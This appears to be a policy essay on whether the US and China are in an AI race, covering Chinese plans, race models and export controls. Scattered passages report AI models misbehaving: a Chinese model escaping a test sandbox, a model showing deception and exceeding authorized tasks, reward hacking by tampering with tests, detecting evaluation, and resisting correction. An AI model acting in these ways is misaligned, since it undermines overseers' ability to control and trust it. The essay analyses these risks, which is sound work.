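Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to a decisive strategic advantage is a dangerous fiction. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete. In The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the specter of Chinese AGI as a justification.

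Part of the evidence comes from China's plans. The 2017 AI plan alarmed Washington with its goal of world leadership by 2030, but its main numerical targets for that year are economic, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The AI Plus program has numerical targets for adoption but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article that draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a commitment to "explore development paths" for it. Even that commitment may be weaker than it seems, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

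How China uses its compute is probably better evidence of whether it is racing than the wording of its plans. China has few advanced chips, and it spreads them among Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and many others. If the government thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would have a strong reason to pool those chips in one project. Transformer found no concerted move to do so, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

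They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists agree. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

This is good evidence that, at least until early 2026, China had no state-run crash program. It is weaker evidence that China isn't racing, because the United States wouldn't count as racing by some of the same tests. Washington hasn't pooled the labs' compute either, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". American companies are the ones trying to build AGI, and the government mostly removes obstacles for them, so a fair comparison has to include Chinese companies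 too.

### What Chinese companies want to build

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, predicting that AI would "march toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. He described an intelligence that could improve itself and help cure diseases or make interstellar travel possible. CSET (2025) noted that this challenged the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

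Chinese labs have since moved closer to the American approach of building ever larger models. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The largest would be more than three times the size of Kimi K3. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

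jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu's speech doesn't fit that very well. If it is true of most of the others, they would see AGI as an extremely valuable product rather than a prize that only one country can win, and they would have less reason to take wild risks to get it first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's side answers that the companies' ambitions are much larger than their budgets. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a small budget is poor evidence of what a company wants, because Chinese labs can't freely buy the best chips and investors are less willing to fund a company that can't get them.

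These labs may also be content to come second. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes them as "fast followers" that have won users and trust by publishing their weights. A lab competing for customers can gain a lot by letting anyone download its models, but it would be foolish to let rivals download its next model if it believed that model would decide the world's future.

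### Chip funds and draft export controls

The Chinese state spends heavily on chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. The money would help any Chinese attempt to build AGI. But China also needs chips for phones, cars, missiles and ordinary uses of AI, and American export controls gave Beijing a strong reason to make its own, whatever it thought about AGI. The fund shows that China wants to be self-reliant in chips, which it has said openly for years.

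On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to a catalogue that restricts what Chinese companies may transfer abroad. The draft would ban 14 of these exports outright and require licenses for the other 26. As ChinaTalk points out, in recent years the catalogue has mostly covered fields where other countries depend on China, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. The proposal suggests that Beijing puts its best AI models in the same group.

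The draft covers core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Regulators define important data as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Companies had to start registering planned exports immediately, before the rules were final, which ChinaTalk says has never happened with earlier additions to the catalogue.

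Officials say they want to keep AI under human control and stop criminals and hostile groups from using it to attack infrastructure. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in the Straits Times, thinks Beijing is signaling that better relations with the West won't make it stand still. China has used such rules as leverage before. In 2020, it added algorithms to the same catalogue while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

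The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licenses, for open-source exports. A government that expected a decisive contest over AGI would probably keep its best model weights in the country. Beijing seems to want the power to withhold frontier models as strategic assets, while still letting companies give most of them away to win users abroad.

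Some Chinese scholars, such as Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, want China to race hard to supply the world's AI and leave the race to AGI to the Americans. Di thinks Americans pursue the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, as if it were divine enlightenment. In *China's AI Strategy*, he urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. He compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside.

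### What Chinese officials and Party writers say

Chinese officials publicly object to the race framing. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun has said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" only get in the way of governing AI. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* quotes him and adds that some in Washington use a "China AI threat" as a pretext for more chip controls. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guo called for all countries to build a common framework, with the United Nations in the main role, to keep AI from "getting out of control".

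Chinese writers aren't consistent about this, however. In *用善治引领“智能向善”* (2026), a conversation about AI governance between the commentators Li Zheng and Zhu Minwu, first published in People's Daily, Zhu warns that new technology may only deepen conflicts between countries if they are obsessed with hegemony and zero-sum games. A few lines later he praises China for being among the world leaders in AI innovation and for leading on governance. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), Zhou Li describes an escalating "model race" and says that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing, citing Kimi K3 as his first example. Bishop (2025) sees a massive effort to catch up with the United States and then surpass it, and reports that Xi Jinping has set the goal of making China a global power in science and technology by 2035. That target date is well after the decisive decade ends.

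On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI, under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

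The essay doesn't call for China to slow down. Qing blames unnamed countries for splitting the AI supply chain with repeated export controls, a month after Beijing proposed controls of its own. Qing suggests that countries begin cooperating in less sensitive areas, such as disaster relief and public health, which wouldn't limit anyone's frontier models. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is looser than the English, and some readers take it to mean only a burst of progress.

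Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more willing to accept delay. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), he said that AI must not become an "arms race" and that it would be better to slow down a little and make superintelligence safe than to rush for quick results. He thinks one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone will take global cooperation.

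Chinese officials were worried about losing control of AI before Mythos Preview. Guidelines written under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and a third version of the guidelines followed in September.

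China's fear of American models seems to have become more specific since Mythos Preview. On September 13, 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. This fear could push China to seek limits on such models, or to get one of its own. Kimi K3 added to the reasons for limits in August, when it got out of a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute and showed that Chinese models can escape controls too.

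China's public statements are weak evidence, since a trailing country gains if its rival slows down or lifts export controls. But they agree fairly well with what China has done. In late 2026, Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with the compute they can get, and the state is pushing for AI adoption, self-reliance and security. Nothing public shows that Beijing is staking the country on reaching AGI first.

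### Can a belief start a race?

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted about his. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviets actually had about four launch pads ready. The false belief helped to start an arms race. The United States built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union, which had been behind, then built even more.

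*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson think the rhetoric can lead to a race. If Washington invests because it believes it is in a race, Beijing may see the investment as a threat and respond, and Washington can then cite the response as proof that it was right. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other less secure.

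How much China's intentions matter depends on what the United States hopes to gain. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that even if many people are building AI very fast, going fast may not be the best move for each of them. The simple game below illustrates this, using invented numbers for how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
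| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries holding back is the best outcome here, because racing is itself dangerous. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. The United States' expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it races, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The United States would therefore race if it thought the chance of China racing was more than one in three, even if China had no plans to race. Good evidence that China intends to hold back could prevent a race that neither country wants.

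If American leaders expect a decisive strategic advantage from racing alone, and value that outcome at 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. They would race even if they were certain China was holding back. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence should therefore matter a lot to people who fear losing to China, but very little to people who want the United States to dominate.

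China could also change its mind. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would start taking AGI seriously, and what Beijing says today does not bind its leaders in 2028. Washington therefore has reason to watch how many chips China can make and whether it starts to pool them, because doing so would give some warning of a crash program.

Beijing has to make the same judgment about Washington. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan told the Chinese outlet Guancha that the last three American administrations have all treated China as their most important competitor in AI. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while experts were meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American researcher at the think tank New America who attended the conference, told Transformer that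 one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

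## Does racing make everyone less safe?

A country can win a race and still be worse off than if nobody had raced. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI they build.

The first danger is losing the race, which a country that is ahead can easily overlook. Someone who gives the United States a 70% chance of winning should also consider the other 30%, and the worse they expect a Chinese victory to be, the more that 30% should worry them.

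### How a race could lead to war

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because the same data center can serve peaceful and military projects.

AI capabilities are hard to judge from outside, so Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could both expect to win a war. For example, one might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

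A race could also shift power quickly, and Fearon's commitment problem explains why a state that expects to weaken might attack early. Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each. One has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the war would do it 20 worth of damage, so fighting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30. It expects its rival's AI to cut its own chance of winning to 10%. Fighting would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the rival could take everything without a war. The weakening state does better to fight now unless it can count on keeping at least 30 later, and its rival can't make a binding promise to leave it that much.

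Nuclear weapons usually prevent such wars by making them too destructive. If the losses from war would be 90, fighting today is worth 50 − 90 = −40, and even giving up the whole dispute is better. But a state might hope to keep an attack limited. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a trailing nuclear power might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories, expecting that the other side wouldn't risk a nuclear reply. The paper cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly fought the leader. Players in a game don't face real nuclear retaliation, so this is fairly weak evidence about what governments would do.

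The dispute over Taiwan, with its chip factories, makes the danger worse. A government that thought its rival was close to a decisive AI would have less patience in a crisis there. It could also be quicker to use its nuclear weapons if it feared a disarming attack, even mistakenly. Rendall and colleagues add that a country losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

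Katzke and Futerman turn the case for racing against itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China knows this. But then China has a very strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true:

- **China hasn't noticed what is at stake.** In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has less reason to hurry.
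- **The United States can hide its project.** This is unlikely, because outsiders can watch its electricity use, supply chains and construction sites.
- **China thinks it can win.** The race is then close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The first case is incomplete because Chinese companies could build superintelligence for commercial reasons even if Beijing never took its military importance seriously, so China could still move quickly without recognizing the stakes. The third case is a bigger problem for people who want a large lead, because the lead that would give American labs time to be careful could also persuade China that it has to attack or be dominated.

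### How people could lose control of AI

Developers train an advanced AI by rewarding certain results, because they can't simply write down what they want it to do. The reward is only a stand-in for their real aim. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend is called the alignment problem.

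Developers can also see what a model does in training but not why, because many different goals can produce the same good behavior. The model might behave differently once it is in use, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if it didn't hate people. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI has more resources and no one switches it off, so it would have reason to resist correction.

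Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. In a review of the evidence that year, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that speed would increase the danger. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research. Much of that research consists of tests to detect when a model is dangerous, and these tests help only if the lab is willing to stop.

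Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. This is a good reason not to stop AI development decades too early. But for speed to do no harm, AI would have to accelerate safety research at least as much as it accelerates everything else. Safety research will probably be harder to automate, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a model's apparent good intentions are real.

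In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much a slower pace might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before they get there. If all three moved at the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

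Gan's results show how competition distorts a lab's choices, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is, because the 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates and gains by beating the others. The contest for first place accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the joint pace, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead.

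The benefit of slowing down also depends on researchers learning something in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would increase the total danger, because people would live longer with each dangerous model.

Even a perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers. Besides misaligned AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each of these five independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. They may not be independent, though, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly is less likely to take over by itself but more useful to a dictator.

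Racing might also produce a dictator in the country that wins. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an AI able to overpower foreign armies could probably use it to overpower their own country's courts and legislature too. A secret, hurried project would leave little time to set up checks on its leaders. This is a serious drawback if the purpose of racing is to protect democracy.

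### Would each country race anyway?

A country might accept all of this and still race because it expected its rival to race. Advocates often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that fit this description and then lower two of them.

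| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But even with these lower values, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

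The payoffs alone therefore don't justify restraint. It is justified only if it also makes the rival less likely to race, or if cooperation brings benefits of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that both are true, but take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10*p* and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. That is far below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier game, where racing alone was nearly as good as mutual restraint.

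How much trust a country needs depends on how it compares the dangers. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cared only about its own survival, it would go ahead. If a reliable way of checking on China cut the 20% to 5%, it would hold back.

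### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, produced the best-known model of how competition affects safety. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
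- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, from 0 to 1, measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to the follower. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so it will try if

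*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as the enmity *e*. With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%.

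| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Risk if *e* = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the model, a larger lead reduces the risk, as Anthropic argues, and so does less hostility, as critics of racing argue. The model doesn't show whether the lead or the hostility would be easier to change. It measures the lead by how much safety the follower must give up to overcome it, and nobody knows how to convert that into months.

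A policy can also change both the lead and enmity. Ding, writing in ChinAI, isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer and argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China. If controls raise the lead from 0.25 to 0.375 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk stays at 50%. In this model, controls make the world safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. They therefore look better to someone who thinks enmity is already at its maximum, because they can't raise it further.

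Fear of disaster lowers the risk in the same way friendship does. If both teams value their own success at 1, a rival's victory at 0 and a disaster at −1, then the rival's victory is halfway between disaster and success, which corresponds to *e* = 0.5. Even two governments that distrust each other completely could therefore become more careful if they feared the technology more.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. In its model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. When they are nearly level, it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to stop them racing. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for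 a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but in the model, a ban would fail under some conditions.

### Will a leader spend its lead on safety?

In Armstrong's model, the leader uses its entire lead for precautions because it gains nothing by finishing early. Real companies do gain from finishing early, since they can start selling sooner and use the new AI system to build the next one. A lead gives them time for precautions, but they may not use it that way.

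Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024 that the United States build a "healthy lead" and "cash in" part of it for extra safety work if necessary. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The plan also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then to get Beijing to accept American safety rules.

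A lead over China also wouldn't remove the competition between American companies. If the labs are the teams in Armstrong's model, *d* is Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its closest competitor. Putting Chinese labs two years behind wouldn't change *d*, so the two American companies would still have a reason to cut corners on safety.

Anthropic makes a better argument about governments, warning that a close contest could make them reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. If China were two years behind, an American rule that delayed every American lab by six months would still leave the United States well ahead. A national lead could therefore make the country safer if Washington used it to make all the American labs slow down together, but it would do much less for safety if Washington left them alone.

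### More competitors and less information

In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues studied, extra teams increase the risk. The table below follows from their formulas when enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
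| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Knowing how capable rivals are can be dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival has a specific reason to cut its precautions. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to weigh a definite loss of safety against a small improvement in its average chance of winning.

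Ding quotes an exception to the rule that extra teams add risk. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. The weak teams then take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk is down to about 5%. The exception also concerns the number of competitors, so it isn't much of an argument against a large lead.

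In later models, ignorance is not always safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks if they discover they are close.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that openness also helps rivals hold back. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research. Each firm can hold back because it would see its rival speed up and could respond. If firms can hide new models until release, one can secretly build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

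The difference comes from how the two models treat time. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to what they learn later. Real developers make new choices every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to labs with powerful unreleased AI models. They designed their model for companies, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

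Fudenberg and Koh also show how much danger companies might tolerate. Suppose that two evenly matched firms can increase their profits by 40% a year at full speed, but by only 20% if they keep pace with safety research. If they cared only about profits, they would be jointly better off at the slower pace only if the chance of disaster at full speed was above about 18% a year (a hazard rate of 0.2). The threshold is this high because a disaster in the model costs a firm only its future profits. If the owners also valued their own survival, they would slow down at a much lower risk.

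Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other factors, such as partial information about capabilities and different levels of enmity between teams. They also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, a lab that is behind could also lose control of a dangerous model, and a widely used AI could fail long after its developer had won.

### What labs did in 2025 and 2026

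American labs compete closely, but they haven't abandoned safety as two perfectly matched teams would in Armstrong's model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

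OpenAI delayed a release even though this could help Anthropic. One explanation is that customers don't want a deceptive assistant, so some precautions make a product more competitive. Armstrong's model leaves out this effect and assumes that precautions only slow a team down. But the delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A harder test of the company's restraint would be a popular, profitable model that its safety researchers suspected was hiding something.

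Anthropic's behavior fits the theory better. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web. A lab that pauses alone gives up its position without stopping the others. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower joint pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the rule achieves much less than it would if it bound every lab. This gives Anthropic a reason for its choice, but every other lab can reason the same way, which keeps the race going.

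Chinese labs publish less about safety. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. American government testers found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models they tested.

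This is fairly good evidence that American labs did more to prevent misuse, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison and a lab may run tests that it doesn't publish. It is weaker evidence that competition erodes safety, because American labs compete most closely at the frontier and also publish more. Money, customers, laws and the views of their staff probably explain much of the difference. The malicious requests also test whether people can misuse a model, which tells us little about whether its developer could lose control of it.

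The most worrying evidence is a November 24, 2026, Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Withholding a model protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the lab can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

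Labs can therefore take precautions with releases while still racing in development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if every lab had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the assumed share, but did not slow down, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%.

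## What policies has the race framing supported?

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted the United States to beat China in AI, but their administrations had different ideas of what winning would be and disagreed about whether it meant keeping American chips out of China or selling them there.

According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes all three has a strong reason to deny a rival chips, because even a short delay might decide the outcome.

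Several of Trump's advisers think AGI is further off. If they are right, delaying China by a few months achieves little, and a country wins by getting others to build on its technology. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. American companies also wanted the customers. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that they had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad.

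The framing also supported deregulation. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which was also the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

After Moonshot and Alibaba introduced strong new models in July 2026, the same worry about China raised more policy questions. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get more of the world to adopt American AI. Tight control of American models would make global adoption harder.

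### The chip rules, from Biden's last week to December 2026

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's controls. By August it had agreed to let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, which was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, in return for 25% of the revenue.

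The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that officials would now judge each application for such chips on its merits instead of starting from a "presumption of denial." China could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and no buyer could use them for military purposes, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing.

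Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion. But Chinese officials told some of the companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that China had not yet bought a single H200.

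On November 19, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast published the government's AI chip license records. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. However, the records marked several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending licensed H200s, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

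Rendall and colleagues see the decision to allow H200 sales to China as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently raced. That is true if racing means denying China chips, but if it means winning customers, as it does for Sacks, the sales were part of the race.

The rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 19, returned US policy to denying Chinese companies advanced computing power. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a total that the largest training runs passed in 2025. The limit therefore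 leaves room for ordinary business use but not for training a frontier model.

A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting from many data centers, but the rule counts linked data centers together. A supplier that can't find out who a data center's customers are must assume it needs a license. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips. But the department will still judge applications case by case, and the rule drops Biden's controls on exporting model weights. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's harder line seems to have prevailed over Lutnick's position.

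Congress wants to go further. By December 4, its leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a tracking or monitoring mechanism.
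- The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as ASML can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. The company has less influence now. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over a scandal involving a customer under investigation for export violations. Congress has yet to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

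### Have export controls worked?

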